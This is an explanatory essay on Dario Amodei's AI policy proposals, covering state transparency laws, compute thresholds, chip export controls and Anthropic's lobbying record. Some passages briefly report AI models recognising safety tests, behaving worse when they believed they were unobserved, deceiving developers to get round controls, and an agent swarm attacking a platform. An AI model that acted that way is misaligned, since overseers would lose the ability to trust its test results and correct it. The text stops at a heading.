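# Dario Amodei's Policy Agenda in "The Adolescence of Technology"

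## What does the essay ask governments to do?

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. On 26 January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words, on his personal website. It covers the dangers of advanced AI and what companies, governments and the rich should do about them. He had voiced most of the warnings before. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that the remedies were newer. Many of the remedies would bind Anthropic and its competitors, so Amodei has a commercial stake in how lawmakers write them.

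The essay is about "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can finish tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The hardware used to train such a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026, he thought powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or much further.

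His five risks come from a thought experiment in which a country of 50 million such geniuses appears around 2027 and a national security adviser has to list the dangers. The country might have hostile aims of its own (autonomy risks). Terrorists might hire its citizens to help them kill people (misuse for destruction). A dictator or a company might control it and use it to dominate everyone else (misuse for seizing power). It might trade peacefully but still cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth in a few hands (economic disruption). Its scientific advances might also change life so fast that they create new problems (indirect effects). Nearly all the policy proposals address the first four risks. For indirect effects, Amodei mostly hopes that trustworthy AI will help people anticipate the problems.

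### The surgical rule and the evidence condition

Before making any proposals, Amodei argues that governments should intervene "as surgically as possible", with rules that are simple, avoid collateral damage and impose the least burden that will do the job. He applies this restraint to laws but not to companies' voluntary measures, because laws coerce people who doubt the risks, and he grants that the doubters might be right. He also fears a backlash, since he thinks alarmists overreached in 2023 and 2024 and helped turn politicians against the whole subject. Finally, he cites Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, where the company kept drawing lines that seemed important in advance but later looked silly.

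Amodei expects that much stronger action may become necessary. He says it would require both stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January 2026 and enough detail about the danger to write a rule that would address it.

The demand for detail is easy to defend, since a vague rule against a poorly defined danger mostly produces paperwork. The demand for evidence is harder to defend, for reasons Amodei himself gives. He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its beliefs so that it thought it was unobserved. He adds that some flaws in training may become evident only when it is too late. If so, clean test results are a poor reason to delay regulation, and a legislature that waits for strong evidence might not get it until after an accident. Amodei also does not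 say how much evidence would be enough, or who should judge.

Amodei soon judged for himself that the condition had been met. By June 2026 he was asking for binding regulation. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the improvement of its models, because AI was playing a growing part in building the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The condition was therefore not an excuse for permanent delay, though the judgment still rested on one executive's reading of the evidence.

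### How a transparency law works

To guard against autonomy risks, Amodei first wants companies to train models to have stable, decent values, develop ways of looking inside them, monitor them in use and publish what goes wrong. But he doubts that all of them will. Some, he writes, have shown "disturbing negligence" about the sexualisation of children in current models, which gives him little hope that they would handle a less familiar danger well. He therefore begins by asking governments for a law that makes every frontier developer disclose what the careful ones already disclose. Targeted rules would come later, once the disclosures had shown where the danger lies.

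California and New York had passed such laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with Anthropic's support. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the California law, which shows how the mechanism works.

Coverage depends first on how much computation is used to train a model. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". If a frontier developer and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more obligations.

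The large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents that result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.

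Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

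Then there are incidents. Developers must report four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

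The deadline is 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue over violations. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers.

Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework and the state can fine it for breaking its promises, but the law sets no level of safety that a model has to reach. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework therefore complies with the law. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it. Any force the law has must come mainly from exposure. Journalists, customers, legislators and rival companies can read the documents companies publish, and staff who work on these risks gain legal protection if they report a serious danger.

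New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's main definitions and most of its disclosure duties. It gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours after they know of one or have good reason to believe one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendment, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial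 Services to administer it. Large developers pay for the office and must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they can operate a frontier model in the state.

SB 53 and RAISE place some duties on companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, though Amodei claims in a footnote that the laws "do not apply at all" to them. In both states, a smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations still has to publish the basic transparency report, report safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) reads California's transparency report requirement the same way. The smaller company is exempt from the framework, the risk summaries and the civil penalty. In New York, the $500 million test was also not yet law when the essay appeared.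 Lawmakers had agreed to adopt it, but the statute still defined covered developers by their spending on computation, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained that month. The error matters for a start-up with little revenue and a lot of investors' money, but hardly at all for a small software firm, which trains nothing near 10^26 operations.

### Models below the threshold

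Legislators cannot directly measure how dangerous a model might be, so they use 10^26 training operations as a proxy. A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that it is a poor one. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 training operations. According to a LessWrong user (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so the company's number and the legal one measure much the same thing, and most of the year's Claude models seem to fall outside the law's definition of a "frontier model".

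Anthropic would not necessarily escape the law. Training one model with more operations than the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and a commenter under backslashN's post noted that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more. In that case the company would still need a framework, but only for its frontier models, and the requirements for release reports and incident reports also apply only to those models. Anthropic could sell a highly capable Claude model trained with fewer operations without a statutory report. If that model later deceived its developers in an alarming way, California law would only encourage Anthropic to report it. A company that kept every model under the threshold would have none of these obligations, whatever its revenue. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, so the gap is more worrying for the developers the law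 is meant to reach, those that would rather not publish them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly said that relying on the threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The threshold may not have been the only obstacle to regulating it. By Amodei's account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so only one of the four kinds of reportable incident, the one about deceiving the developer, could plausibly have applied.

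Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models than rivals' models, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he concedes that the company cannot see its rivals' figures. The lower threshold would help for a while, but the improvements in method that kept strong models under 10^26 will presumably keep later ones under 10^25. McCandlish wants regulators to consider capabilities as well as the size of a training run.

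Nobody can apply a capability test until the model exists. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, favouring tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a computation test before training, but outsiders cannot easily verify the result while laboratories keep their figures secret, and outside estimates of Anthropic's computation had been too high. A sensible revision would probably use both tests, with computation flagging models early and capability catching those it missed. The legislature would have to make the change, since the department can only recommend it.

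### Biological weapons

Amodei comes closest to asking governments for more than disclosure when he discusses biology. He thinks few people have both the skill to make a plague and the wish to release one, and he worries that an AI tutor could teach the skill to someone who has only the wish. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

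Amodei supports mandatory screening of gene synthesis orders. Gene synthesis companies make DNA on request, and at the time of the essay no federal rule required them to check whether an order contained part of a pathogen. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order that included the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Screening fits his rule that government intervention should be surgical, because it affects a small industry and many ways of making a biological weapon involve ordering DNA. It also works whether or not the customer had help from an AI. He treats screening as a supplement to safeguards on AI models.

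Amodei writes that the time for legislation targeting the models themselves "may be approaching soon". He does not say what such a law would require, but his account of the economics suggests a duty to run safeguards like Anthropic's classifiers and to show that they resist attack. These classifiers are separate programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons, and on some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor that drops its classifiers saves that money and leaves the public with the risk. No law required any company to keep them, and such a duty would remove the temptation to drop them.

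The remaining biological proposals call for government spending more than restrictions. They include funding research into air purification and rapid vaccines, and promising in advance to buy protective equipment at a fixed price in an emergency, so that manufacturers have a reason to stockpile it. Amodei also thinks a treaty restricting AI-assisted bioweapons has some chance even with hostile governments, because dictatorships do not want plagues either, though he is sceptical of most other international cooperation on AI.

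### Limits on states and on AI companies

Amodei asks for something different when the risk is that someone will misuse AI to seize power, because a government could be the one to do it. He wants democracies to have strong military AI, and he wants to stop China from getting advanced chips. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

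Amodei thinks governments clearly should not use AI for mass surveillance of their own people or for mass propaganda. He does not think existing American law is enough to prevent such surveillance. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but he suspects that a government could constitutionally record conversations in public places on a huge scale. Until now, people were protected because nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and infer the loyalties of most citizens. He would therefore support new civil-liberties legislation or perhaps a constitutional amendment, though he drafts neither. His diagnosis is still persuasive because he explains that this protection depended on the cost of labour and why that cost is about to disappear.

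Amodei is more permissive about fully autonomous weapons and AI for military strategy, since democracies may need both to defend themselves. He fears too few "fingers on the button". An army of drones has no soldiers who might refuse an order, so a handful of people could use it against their own country. He asks for great caution and oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive.

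These limits became the subject of a dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute shows why Amodei's point about the Fourth Amendment matters in practice. A contract that allows all lawful uses allows any form of surveillance that the law permits. Without a statute, the limit lasts only as long as a supplier insists on it and the government cannot switch to a more willing one.

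Amodei hopes that democracies that have limited their own use of AI can then build an international taboo against abusing it. He would class some large-scale uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, as crimes against humanity. He admits that the political mood is against international norms, and he doesn't name a court or treaty that would put this into effect.

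He also lists AI companies, including his own, among the groups that might seize power. They control large datacenters and the best models, and some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which protects shareholders and catches fraud, can handle this risk. But his remedy is mostly voluntary. Companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let single individuals use vast computing power unaccountably, and not to turn their products into propaganda. He wants someone to watch the companies and their ties to government, but doesn't say who. He ranks the companies last among the four groups he worries about, well below the Chinese government, but he writes that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny", and his remedy is weak by that standard.

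### Jobs, wealth and tax

Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Most of his proposed responses are for private parties. He says AI companies should steer business customers towards doing more with the same staff, employers should reassign people before dismissing them, and rich people should give money away. He reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. He asks governments for better data and progressive taxation. Official statistics lack frequent, detailed figures on which firms and industries are adopting AI, and Anthropic's published index of how people use its own models fills a small part of the gap. The tax could be general or aimed at AI companies, and he warns billionaires that if they oppose a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". He doesn't specify a rate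 or a tax base.

The essay's closest thing to a calculation is a footnote on how large AI revenues might grow. Amodei puts the value of all labour at $60 trillion a year. If AI took over a quarter of that work, worth $15 trillion at human wages, and did it for 20% of the price, revenue would be $3 trillion a year. He imagines that AI, chip and software companies with that revenue would be worth about $30 trillion, and that personal fortunes would reach well into the trillions.

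He uses these figures to show how concentrated wealth could become, but they also bear on the choice between his two taxes. In the example, workers lose up to $15 trillion in wages and AI suppliers receive $3 trillion. The other $12 trillion stays with the businesses that bought the cheaper labour or passes to their customers as lower prices. A tax on AI companies alone could therefore replace at most a fifth of the lost wages, even if it took every dollar of revenue, and a real tax would take far less. The losses would be smaller than in the example, because some displaced workers would find other jobs and, as Amodei notes, cheaper labour would raise demand for it, but the proportions would still favour a general tax. Amodei's comparison of modern fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's implies an American economy of about $30 trillion, so the $60 trillion must be a worldwide figure. Much of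 the displaced work would therefore be outside the United States, where an American tax that paid for American relief would not reach it. A tax on profits would also have raised little at the start because, as Kahn noted, Anthropic and most companies that only build AI were then losing a great deal of money.

Amodei took a shorter list of requests to Congress than the essay contains. He told Axios in January that his message included transparency legislation, an end to exports of advanced chips and other high-tech components to China, and a tax on ultra-wealthy AI executives. Axios did not list gene synthesis screening or limits on surveillance, and the tax had narrowed from a general or industry-wide levy to one on a few very rich people. In February, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*, he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and, separately,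 Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat. The chip request drew the quickest response, with Warren announcing a bipartisan bill after their meeting to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China.

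## Why does Amodei want to stop chip sales to China, and does the argument hold?

Amodei ranks the chip ban above everything else he asks of governments. In the January essay Amodei calls it "perhaps the most important single action we can take". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chips, and the machines that make them, are the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI.
2. China is several years behind the United States in making the most advanced chips in quantity.
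3. Powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years.
4. If democracies refuse to sell China chips, chipmaking tools and datacenters, they therefore gain a lead of a few years. This is the "buffer", which they can spend on building powerful AI more carefully.

The lead matters to Amodei because he thinks a country whose military controlled powerful AI would outsmart any country without it. Drones and cyberdefences would not save the weaker side, because it would need comparable AI to make good ones. The leader might also pull further ahead, since each generation of AI helps to design the next. He accepts in a footnote that the controls can gain a few years at most, because China will eventually build its own chips.

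### Why he rejected a pause

The buffer is also Amodei's alternative to a pause. In January he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The method for building powerful AI is so simple, he argues, that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. If every democracy held back, autocracies would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. On these assumptions, democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Chip controls lengthen the lead and so allow the only slowdown he considers realistic, a "slight moderation" in the pace. In another footnote, he also calls them a great example of surgical regulation, because they are simple and "appear to mostly just work".

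The argument also depends on democracies using their lead over China to develop AI more carefully. But the companies in those countries are racing each other. A company that is a year ahead of China and a month ahead of its nearest American competitor cannot spend that year on safety without losing its customers. Amodei sees this problem and says a common legal framework can handle it. But the transparency laws he backed in January only make companies disclose what they do, so they would not have made anyone slow down. The binding rules he asked for in June come closer to ensuring that the lead is used for safety.

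### What a lead can buy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agrees with the essay's core message, responded with a list of objections, several about the buffer. He grants that democracies with more computing power ("compute") than their adversary could use only as much as the adversary does on capabilities and put the rest toward safety.

In a purely illustrative case, a coalition of democracies has ten units of compute and its rival has one. The coalition puts one unit into making its models more capable and nine into safety research, testing and monitoring. If progress depended only on compute, the two sides would advance at the same speed. The coalition would keep any lead it started with, while giving safety nine times the compute of the rival's whole AI effort. If each side had only one unit, any compute the coalition gave to safety would slow it relative to its rival.

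Greenblatt doubts that this would gain much time when it matters most, after AI systems have taken over AI research. Progress would then be much faster, so even a five- to tenfold cut in compute might delay things only briefly. If, for example, automation had made research ten times faster, what used to be a year of progress would take about five weeks. If a tenfold cut in compute slowed research tenfold, that progress would take a year again. But research also depends on ideas and on work that needs little compute, so the cut might slow it only threefold. The same progress would then take less than four months, and the coalition would have given up nine-tenths of its capabilities compute for about ten extra weeks. Greenblatt concludes that a compute lead probably does allow a moderate slowdown, which is close to what Amodei claims.

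His objection about theft is more damaging. He thinks AI companies' security is so weak that the most capable adversaries could steal their models, and a stolen model eliminates the lead however few chips the thief has. Greenblatt adds that the United States could steal models too, so if security is weak, it is not clear that the country has to race to keep up. Chips would still matter after a theft, because a country needs them to run the model, and much of the power of Amodei's "country of geniuses" comes from the number of copies. With a tenth of the compute, the rival in the example could run roughly a tenth as many. The country with more chips would have a real military advantage, but that advantage would not give anyone extra time to make the next model safe.

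Greenblatt also questions how safe a lead would make anyone. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20% even in an optimistic case where Anthropic is three months ahead. He thinks two or three years, used well, would reduce the risk substantially, but he does not expect anyone to have that long. These are one researcher's judgments, and a three-month lead for one company is much shorter than the lead Amodei hopes democracies will get. Still, they suggest that the safety benefit of a buffer depends heavily on whether it lasts months or years.

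Finally, Greenblatt thinks the two sides could verify and enforce a mutual slowdown, though he doesn't expect the political will for one. The best deals would be harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties, but some deals would be very easy to enforce, such as an agreement that each side destroy a large fraction of its compute. Amodei's first premise supports Greenblatt. If powerful AI depends on huge numbers of scarce chips, inspectors could count them. They would have a harder job than export officials, because they would also have to find the chips that China makes for itself. But if chips matter enough for a sales ban to hold China back for years, it is hard to believe that a treaty limiting them couldn't be meaningfully enforced at all.

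### The case for selling

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, and the White House argued the opposite in early 2026. Axios reported their view that dependence on American technology hampers China's attempts to overtake the United States in chips. The mechanism is plausible. A Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to buy worse ones at home, so Chinese chipmakers lose revenue and the demanding customers who would help them improve, whereas a ban gives them a captive market. Nvidia's chief executive still held a version of this view in December. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on its technology, but he added that America should get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

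Amodei compares these chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He gives a better answer in footnote 35, where he argues that China is determined to build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, so selling them won't get it "addicted." Building that industry will take many years, and until then sales would only give China's AI a big boost. He says he would oppose the sales even if powerful AI were much further away.

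If powerful AI is two or three years away, Amodei has the stronger argument. Chips sold today would train and run models during the years he cares about, while any damage to Chinese chipmakers would mostly come later. Over 15 years, the argument for keeping China dependent on foreign chips is stronger, and his reply relies on a claim about Beijing's determination that he asserts without demonstrating. But he also proposes withholding chipmaking tools, and Chinese chipmakers would gain less from a captive market if they couldn't buy the machines needed to supply it.

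Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia profits from selling chips, and Anthropic profits if its Chinese competitors can't get them.

### Is compute still the bottleneck?

Anthropic's own chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, complicated the first premise in a December 2026 article. He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a developer get more from the same chips, had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. A country short of chips can copy a method once it leaks or is published. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to run the experiments that reveal which methods work. Chips therefore seem to limit how fast a country can discover methods, and how many copies of a model it can run, more than they limit how good a model it can train once it knows the methods.

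Amodei has stated the premise more strongly than this evidence supports. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he wrote that because of the scaling laws, China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". But scaling laws describe how models improve as developers add compute and data while keeping roughly the same method, so they do not rule out a rival building a more powerful model with fewer chips and a better method.

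Chinese laboratories can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In his July post, Amodei says that this takes much less compute than training from scratch and so lets China "partially evade chip bans". On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), cited an American official who said that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one of several factors.

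On the 2026 evidence, chip controls are a reasonable way to stay ahead of China, but distillation makes it doubtful that they can gain years for safety. A laboratory that learns from a stronger model will usually trail it, so chip controls may still keep China from taking the lead, as Amodei says. But he also says that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. That is shorter than the few years he promised in the January essay, and close to the lead at which Greenblatt still puts the chance of takeover at 20%. American companies could protect a longer lead by keeping their best models off the market, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query, but they would lose the revenue.

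### The fight in Congress

American policy was moving away from Amodei's position when he published the essay. President Trump had approved limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls. The year before, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before exporting to China. Congress dropped a version of the act from the annual defence bill.

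When Amodei visited the Senate on 10 February, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act over the objections of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. After meeting him, Elizabeth Warren announced a Senate version of the bill, which she described as a reworking of the GAIN AI Act. Amodei's visit may have helped, but Warren and her Republican co-sponsor, Jim Banks, were building on earlier bills. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* endorsed OVERWATCH and a second bill, the MATCH Act, as "a good first step" and called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking tools among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

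In July Banks got OVERWATCH into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That month lawmakers also moved to add MATCH and the Chip Security Act, and Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. By early December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the bills would do the following:

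- **OVERWATCH** would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips by remote access to datacenters abroad.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped overseas.
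- **MATCH** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

A scandal probably did more for the bills than any AI company's lobbying. In November, news outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates told The Straits Times that this made chip legislation more likely to pass. Huang later testified that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the affair.

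On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the defence bill. This was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Huang conceded at a hearing the same day that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. His concession is hard to reconcile with Amodei's January footnote that the controls mostly just work, but by July Amodei himself was writing about "rampant smuggling".

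As of 4 December the bills were not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If they pass, they will give Amodei less than he asked for. The House version of OVERWATCH had a two-year ban, and an 18-month ban starting around the new year would run out in mid-2028 unless Congress or the administration extended it. The government could also keep licensing sales of chips below the Blackwell level case by case, as it does for the previous generation's H200. Tracking could start late too. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require it. Inspections are only one of the permitted methods, and the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random ones, so a smuggler could prepare for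 them.

### From "untenable" to "at least try"

Amodei softened his position on a pause within five months. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the report called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. When ABC News asked Amodei about this the following week, he said that "we should be willing to at least try" (Leath, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). All the relevant developers would have to agree, including those in adversary countries, and the agreement would have to be verifiable.

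These conditions are as strict as his January objections, but they leave more room for diplomacy. In January he cited the lack of enforcement as a reason to dismiss a pause. By June he was treating verification as something for negotiators to work out. He also told ABC that he doesn't trust China at all, but that is no reason to refuse talks, because verification is mainly needed between countries that don't trust each other.

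Amodei did not soften his position on chips. In July, Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights (which anyone can download and run), nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Officials considered restrictions, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter against them. Anthropic did not sign, and Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied in his post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He wrote that barring American businesses from using them would not stop terrorists from doing so, and that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army and never released.

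He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The tests would work only if they were global, and he thought even the Chinese Communist Party might accept them, because biological weapons threaten China too. A testing agreement would be more limited than a pause, but outsiders would still need a way to check what Chinese laboratories are doing.

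## How does the agenda compare with Anthropic's lobbying on state bills and federal preemption?

Anthropic had been lobbying on state AI laws for 18 months when Amodei published the essay in January. Its lobbying record is more consistent with the essay's preference for light rules than with its claim to stand apart from politics.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans that met certain standards, and a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on them. The state could have sued a company whose plan fell short even if nobody had been harmed.

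Anthropic (2024) objected to that power in a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July. It did not support the bill as written, but promised to if lawmakers made all of its changes. Under the main change, companies would decide what went into their own plans. The state could act before a disaster only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that AI developers have a duty to try to stop terrorists from planning attacks with their models because, unlike laptop makers, they can train their products to refuse.

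The company also wanted to abolish the new agency, drop identity checks on large cloud customers, narrow the whistleblower protections and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

Lawmakers dropped the agency and made many of the other changes. On 21 August Amodei signed a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom. In it, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. The company was still concerned about the mandatory audits, because a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors, and about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. The letter did not endorse the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later, in KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said the company had had "mixed feelings"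 about the bill.

Like the January essay, both letters warn against rigid rules. But Amodei asked for more in August 2024 than he did in January 2026. He warned Newsom that if a law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. The January essay recommends starting with transparency and proposes nothing on liability, although AI had become far more capable by then. In June 2026 Amodei gave a political explanation, writing that measures like transparency laws were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible".

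### The ten-year ban

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times article on 5 June. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) and The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported his opposition. He sympathised with the wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but he thought AI might change the world within two years. He wrote that a ban without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds".

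Amodei was objecting to preemption without a federal standard. Suppose California requires developers to report dangerous incidents. Congress could replace that law with a federal reporting requirement, but if it only overrode the law, developers would not have to report to anyone.

Amodei accepted that a national standard could preempt state laws. He wanted the standard to require developers to publish their testing policies and explain how they were reducing risks. In the meantime, he wanted state laws to stay narrow and focus on transparency. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from Trump's budget bill.

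In December Trump returned to preemption with an executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law, but he can direct federal agencies to act against it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) identified several ways the order could be used against laws like New York's, including action by the Federal Trade Commission. Amodei published the January essay six weeks later and never named preemption in it. The closest he came was a complaint about the government's "support for extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI". The omission is strange, because the essay's first step relies on state transparency laws that the White House was trying to overturn.

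### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's second attempt, on 8 September 2025, a few days before the legislature passed it. The company still preferred federal rules, but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It asked for three later improvements: a better way of deciding which models to cover, more detail about developers' tests, and power for regulators to update the rules. It worried that the computation threshold might miss powerful models, as happened in 2026, when most of Anthropic's own models fell below the threshold.

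Lawmakers had removed a requirement for third-party audits from SB 53 earlier that month, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*, and Anthropic did not ask them to restore it. Amodei told KQED that the bill could go further, but that same month he favoured "a very loose set of requirements" that would not slow innovation, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI*. All of this closely matches the January essay.

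His account of New York is less complete. The essay lists the RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic supported, but Anthropic supported it only after it was revised to look much more like California's SB 53. When the legislature first passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, Jack Clark, complained publicly that key definitions were too broad and that developers might not get a chance to correct a faulty safety plan. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with California's weaker wording. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislators won back some stricter terms. Anthropic welcomed the result, and Hochul signed the law eight days after Trump's order.

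### "A policy actor and not a political one"

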